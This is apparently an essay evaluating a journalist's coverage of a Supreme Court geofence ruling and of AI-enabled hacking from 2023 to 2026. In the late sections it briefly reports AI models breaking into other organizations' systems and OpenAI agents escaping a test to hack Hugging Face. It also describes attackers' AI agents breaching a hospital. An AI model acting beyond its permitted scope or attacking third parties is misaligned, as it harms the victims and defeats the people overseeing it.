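That case began with the robbery of a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, in May 2019. Police drew a circle with a radius of 150 meters around the building. Google first gave them anonymous location data for the phones inside it during the hour around the robbery. The police chose some of those phones, and Google provided a two-hour record of their movements, including those outside the circle. It then named three users, including Okello Chatrie. The Supreme Court had to decide whether the police had violated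 the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches.

Surveillance is often secret, but a court case produces a public record that anyone can compare with the news coverage. Starks covered the Supreme Court's geofence warrant case in a preview, a report on the oral argument and a story on the ruling. The preview, *Supreme Court is about to decide how far geofence warrants can go* (2026), was the most balanced. It reported the government's argument that people give up their privacy when they share information with a company, and that location data is like a boot print left at a crime scene. It also gave the view of Brent Skorup of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that digital records are a person's property. Starks disclosed that Cato had filed a brief for Chatrie, the defendant, and quoted Google's brief. His figure of 17.5 acres for the search area is consistent with the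 radius in the Court's opinion.

On April 27, in *Supreme Court justices skeptically question both sides in geofence surveillance case*, Starks warned that predicting a ruling from the justices' questions is "famously fraught". He then reported that Orin Kerr, a Stanford law professor who had filed a brief on the government's side, expected the Court to say that police could draft geofence warrants lawfully if they limited them in time and space. Starks also quoted Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which had filed a brief for Chatrie, and he identified which side each man was on. EPIC promoted the article on its website the same day, quoting Butler.

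On June 29, the Court held by six votes to three that the police had carried out a search when they obtained Chatrie's location data. It left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid, which was the subject of Kerr's prediction. Casey Waughn, a privacy lawyer, had told Starks something more useful in April. She noticed that Chatrie's lawyer had offered the justices separate arguments based on privacy and on property. Five justices accepted the privacy argument, and Neil Gorsuch reached the same result through the property argument.

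Starks reported all of this correctly in *Supreme Court delivers 'major win' for tech privacy in Chatrie ruling*, including that the Court had "punted" on the warrant. The words "major win" come from Andrew Ferguson, a law professor who has written a book about the dangers of police use of data. The other outside comments came from the American Civil Liberties Union, one of Chatrie's lawyers and two more groups that favor limits on surveillance. An update later that day added three of the five comments. Starks quoted no prosecutor or police organization, although 32 attorneys general had backed the government, so the only criticism of the ruling came from Justice Samuel Alito's dissent.

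"Major win" is a fair description of the legal principle, since the reasoning could protect other records that people keep with technology companies. The immediate effect on geofence warrants is smaller, because Google moved location histories from its servers to users' devices in July 2025 and has told the Court that it can no longer answer warrants for them.

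## Reporting claims about AI and hacking, 2023 to 2026

By late January 2023, less than two months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, Starks was writing about how criminals might use it. Claims about AI and hacking were harder to check than a court ruling, because they came mostly from security companies and government officials, and many were predictions.

Reposted copies of his two 2023 newsletters on the subject have no byline. But he was the author of the Cybersecurity 202 at the time, and he mentioned on a podcast that May that he had written both.

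### ChatGPT and malware

The Washington Post's *Yes, ChatGPT can write malicious code — but not well* (2023) was mainly about a report by Recorded Future, a company that sells security products or services. Within days of ChatGPT's launch, the company found people on the dark web, where criminals trade anonymously, advertising "buggy, but functional" malware (malicious software), scams and lessons in tricking victims, all made with the chatbot's help. None of this had done as much damage as ransomware. The malware was also worse than what government-backed hackers write, and Recorded Future thought those hackers already had better tools.

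Recorded Future expected ChatGPT to help people with weak programming skills, but thought they would still need a basic to intermediate grasp of security and computing. That leaves a fairly narrow group of people who know how to use the code but couldn't write it.

Starks handled the report with some care. He wrote that the criminals were not just boasting, because Recorded Future had reproduced their work, but he did not quote an outside specialist on whether the company's own conclusions were sound. He also noticed that some forum members were citing earlier studies of ChatGPT, and news articles about those studies, to make themselves look more credible. Coverage like his could therefore help promote the people he was writing about.

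Much of the other research he cited came from companies too. Check Point had used ChatGPT to produce every step of an infection. CyberArk, he wrote, "went so far as to conclude" that ChatGPT could write malware that changes its appearance to avoid detection. These results seem to contradict the headline, but they came from professional researchers, and Starks concluded that "it matters an awful lot who uses it". On defensive uses, he took a quotation from Bloomberg in which Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne said that the world has few malware analysts, which made ChatGPT a "sizable force multiplier".

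Near the end, Starks added his own caution: "Limits today, though, don't necessarily mean limits tomorrow." This was a safe prediction because it gave no date or details. But a reader who remembered only "not well" from the headline would have been badly out of date within a few years.

### Officials' warnings and Joyce's forecast

In early May 2023, Starks reported bigger claims with less evidence behind them. The Cybersecurity 202's *U.S. officials say AI will be a big cyberthreat* covered a week of warnings from Washington and from the RSA Conference, the security industry's annual gathering in San Francisco.

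Jen Easterly, then director of CISA, told a House panel that AI and China were the two "epoch-defining" threats. She said governments had built and kept nuclear weapons and had good reasons not to use them, while companies whose job is to maximize profits were building AI. In an interview with Starks at an event run by the news site MeriTalk and the security company Axonius, she said she worried about cyberweapons, biological weapons and foreign influence on the 2024 election, but that she was no expert on AI. She was worried about companies developing AI without safeguards, but less sure about any particular attack.

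Rob Joyce, the National Security Agency's director of cybersecurity, expected AI to make phishing (emails that trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful links) much more effective, because a Russian hacker with poor English could now write a convincing message. He did not expect AI to produce "some magical technical capability" soon, but he expected that in about a year there would be "a bunch of examples of where it's been weaponized", including some that had succeeded.

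Joyce was mostly right. In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI reported that hackers linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia had used OpenAI's models to research targets, fix code and draft phishing messages. The companies had found no significant attack that depended on the models. The same month, Hong Kong police described a fraud in which an employee paid out about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated copies of colleagues. So by mid-2024 there were real examples of use, including at least one large fraud that succeeded, but little public evidence that AI was breaking into networks. AI-written phishing, the use Joyce stressed, is hard to count because it is hard to tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote a polished email.

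In the newsletter, Starks was less critical of an argument from Rep. Carlos Giménez, a Florida Republican, that the US could not slow down AI because its adversaries would not, and that the only defense against AI was AI. Starks quoted no one who disagreed, but he noted that all the government's efforts were at an early stage.

### His own opinions in 2023

Starks rarely gives his own opinion of AI in his articles, but he gave one in an interview in The CyberWire's *Iran integrates influence and cyber operations* (2023), the day after the newsletter on officials' warnings. He had just come back from the RSA Conference, where many companies were announcing generative AI products. "I think part of it is marketing," he said, though he wondered if he was being too skeptical.

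Starks noticed that the people warning about AI could not give "a really solid answer" about why they were worried. He thought Easterly had given perhaps the best answer, even though it amounted to saying that nobody knew. He found the fears about phishing emails and disinformation most convincing. He didn't think AI was very good at writing malware yet, although "it might be later".

On AI in general, Starks placed himself between his childhood fear of the Terminator films and a New Yorker essay by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang. He took the essay to mean that chatbots were not such a big deal, though he admitted he might be oversimplifying it. He thought AI could be scary but that people might also be overreacting.

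These were reasonable opinions in May 2023. They don't show what he thinks now, and his CyberScoop stories from 2025 and 2026 contain almost no such opinions.

### AI as a regular subject at CyberScoop

AI is still only one part of Starks's beat. In early December 2026, CyberScoop had filed two of his eight latest stories under AI. One was about Signal, which had blocked Apple's and Google's AI features from taking screenshots of its messaging app.

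Many of his AI stories come from public events where officials talk about their plans. CyberScoop's *AI can help track an ever-growing body of vulnerabilities, CISA official says* (2025) came from one such event. Chris Butera of CISA said that a program the agency sponsors had published details of 40,000 vulnerabilities (flaws that attackers can use) in the previous year. No organization could easily check its systems against so many. He thought automation would help, "and that's where maybe AI can help us", but the headline left out the "maybe".

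The other speakers in the story also favored AI for defense. A CIA official was "quite bullish", and a State Department official wanted a "virtual assistant" but insisted that people make the final decision. An executive from GDIT, a technology contractor, said AI was good at sifting through data. Starks disclosed that the event was GDIT's and that CyberScoop's owner had produced it, but he did not quote anyone with doubts or give an example of a system already doing the work.

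Starks added more of his own reporting in early 2026, in CyberScoop's *US wants to push its view of AI cybersecurity standards*. Alexandra Seymour, an official in the national cyber director's office, had said in a speech that the administration would use diplomacy to promote American standards for AI cybersecurity. Starks compared this with the White House's AI Action Plan from the previous summer, which let readers see what was new in the speech. In the plan, the White House had promised to promote American approaches to governing AI but had not explicitly mentioned cybersecurity standards. Starks also noted that the government had already issued two guides for an international audience, and that other countries were trying to shape the standards too.

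That spring, new models from the big AI companies made the subject more urgent. In May, Chuck Schumer, the Senate's top Democrat, asked DHS for a plan to help state and local governments defend themselves against attacks in which AI does some or all of the hacking. MeriTalk's *Schumer Presses DHS for Frontier AI Cyber Response Plan for SLTT Governments* named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as two of the models he had in mind. Schumer was particularly concerned about small and rural governments without their own security staff.

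CyberScoop's *Sen. Schumer seeks DHS plan on AI cyber coordination* reported that Schumer wanted the plan by July 1. He doubted that DHS could coordinate the work, because the government had cut funding for a center that shares threat information with states and cities, and CISA had no Senate-confirmed director. As an opposition leader writing a public letter, Schumer had an incentive to make DHS look unprepared, but the funding cut and the vacancy were both real.

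### "Dragged to the surface"

In September 2026, Starks reported that several officials were arguing that AI mostly exposes old weaknesses rather than creating new ones. If so, the best protection is still basic cyber hygiene, such as installing updates and controlling who can log in.

In *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries* (2026), Starks reported that Jason Bilnoski, a senior official in the FBI's cyber division, believed AI was making hackers faster and more capable, and that this would get worse. But FBI investigators kept finding that intruders had got in through basic failures, even in cases that involved AI. "What will prevent the attacks in the next 18 months", Bilnoski said, are the things that would have prevented yesterday's.

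Bilnoski's evidence is hard to assess. He spoke of an "exponential increase" in hackers' use of AI and pointed to a new section of the FBI's annual crime report, but Starks gave no figures from it and did not say how many cases Bilnoski was describing. Bilnoski also made a weaker claim in the same story, that ten basic measures would "certainly reduce the risk", which is much easier than preventing an attack. The FBI released a new cyber strategy on the day the story came out, so its officials had something to promote. In the strategy, the FBI describes AI as shortening the time an intrusion takes and letting less skilled people attempt one, which is consistent with what Bilnoski said about hackers.

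The next day, Starks quoted Sean Cairncross, then national cyber director, in *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says* (2026). Cairncross said AI "hasn't created a new set of problems" by finding vulnerabilities and writing code, but had "dragged to the surface" problems that had existed for decades because organizations had neglected basic security.

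This is plausible but incomplete. A flaw that an AI model finds in a twenty-year-old program had been there for twenty years. But a flaw does much less harm when nobody knows about it than when anybody with a cheap model can find it, so AI can greatly increase the danger without creating new flaws.

The argument also suited the administration. If the trouble is old software and lazy maintenance, responsibility falls on the organizations that run the software, and there is less reason to regulate AI companies. Cairncross wanted to avoid regulation. *Sean Cairncross out as national cyber director* (Otto, 2026) reports that he had no technical or cybersecurity background and that he helped shape a June executive order asking AI companies to submit new models for voluntary testing. His policy chief joined OpenAI in October. Cairncross was not a neutral judge of the question, though he may still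 have been right about old weaknesses.

Starks's September 10 story includes a fact that fits Cairncross's argument badly. Between quotations from Cairncross, Starks mentioned that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident that week in which one of its models broke into other organizations' systems. He did not connect this to Cairncross's claim. The model may well have exploited old weaknesses, but an AI company's own product breaking into a stranger's network is a new kind of problem. Better cyber hygiene might have protected the victims, but it would not have stopped the model from trying to break in.

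In *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity* (2026), Starks reported that at an event on September 29, Cairncross advised chief executives to find out which AI agents, programs that act on their own, were running on their systems and what those agents had permission to reach. Companies have long had to control access to their systems, but few had to do it for AI agents before. Cairncross also said the government was getting AI models into critical infrastructure "as quickly as possible" to strengthen its defenses. He was answering questions from the head of USTelecom, a trade group for the companies that would be using the models.

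Two days later Cairncross spoke at an event hosted by The Washington Post. In *National cyber director*, Starks (2026) described the pressure on the administration more fully than in his earlier stories. Some members of Congress and some AI executives wanted rules, which Trump had rejected. The pressure came partly from a July incident in which OpenAI's agents went outside a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Cairncross replied that engineering work on the problem had since grown "by an order of magnitude". He also warned that once a government starts to "adjust the dials directly", it rarely stops.

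The first of these answers needed a follow-up, because an order of magnitude means roughly ten times as much, and Starks gave no starting figure or source for it. He also didn't quote any supporter of regulation in reply to the second. A reporter can't always ask questions at someone else's event, but he can call a critic afterwards, as Starks did for his longer story about CISA. His three stories about Cairncross that autumn are good records of what the national cyber director wanted people to believe, with useful background, but Starks tested very little of it.

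### The attacks of late 2026

A better test came in November, when governments began to describe attacks carried out mostly by AI. Starks's colleagues wrote CyberScoop's main stories about these warnings. Johnson (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. The attackers were using automated tools that security professionals had designed to test their clients' defenses.

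The British officials largely agreed with Bilnoski and Cairncross. They wrote that none of the attacks or vulnerabilities were novel, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Automated attacks also make a lot of "noise", which helps defenders notice them. Only the speed, persistence and low cost of the attacks had changed.

But the effort and time an attack takes matter a great deal. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike described an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina in which the attacker gave an AI agent only rudimentary instructions. The agent found and used a way in after 90 minutes. Attackers who once ignored small hospitals as too much trouble may now find them worth attacking. Other analysts told Johnson that hackers were increasingly making new malware for each target, which makes it harder to work out who is responsible. CrowdStrike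 sells protection against these attackers, so its account deserves the same caution as any vendor report, but the British agency had nothing to sell and reported the same trend.

On December 1, CISA published its own guidance. Otto (2026) reports in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* that Switzerland, Italy and Germany issued similar alerts, all describing familiar attacks that now moved faster and reached further. Four days later, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. Skinner (2026) noted in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI did not name the agencies or the attackers. CISA said only that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. The warnings are good evidence that the attacks were happening,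 but they give little indication of how common they were.

The officials Starks quoted in September were right about how attackers get in, but less convincing about how to respond. Organizations have failed to take their advice for decades, so repeating it is a weak plan when attackers speed up. Routine maintenance alone also can't protect an organization if the encryption standard it follows is weak. Skinner reported that the chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had warned that advances in AI could threaten the encryption standards that protect internet traffic. Federal agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", but they urged organizations to move to stronger standards sooner.

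### When patching causes the outage

Colleen Ferranti, another FBI official, told the same conference in September that installing security updates every quarter was no longer enough and that organizations needed to "patch-all-of-the-time", starting with the greatest risks.

In November a series of failures hit banking, communications and aviation systems. In *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*, Starks (2026) reported that the likely cause was the rush to install updates, and that Trump administration officials had found no evidence of hacking. Sen. Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said AI was finding flaws across huge numbers of systems. Companies then had to fix them immediately, often all at once, on systems that could not cope with so much change.

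The headline was stronger than the evidence in the story. Administration witnesses at a House hearing blamed the outages on patching, but Starks noted that they did not say AI had found the flaws. That claim came from Democrats in Congress and from The Washington Sun's account of private briefings by industry and government officials. One witness, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, said the outages were unrelated. Rep. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, told him they were "not coincidences".

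Separate reporting the same day made the link more credible. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) cited cybersecurity experts who thought AI was driving the need for emergency patches and warned that rushed patches can fail when they change core systems. Microsoft alone had fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities that month, nearly 20 times the previous year's figure.

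Starks was more skeptical at the hearing than he had been in his stories about Cairncross. When Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said that new technology allowed CISA to do its job despite the staff cuts, Starks added that Mullin "didn't say what technology he meant". He also reported that Rep. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, defended the rapid patching as vital to security while accepting that it might cause more outages. Ferranti's advice may still be right, but an organization that follows it also needs time to test the updates and a way to keep running when one fails.
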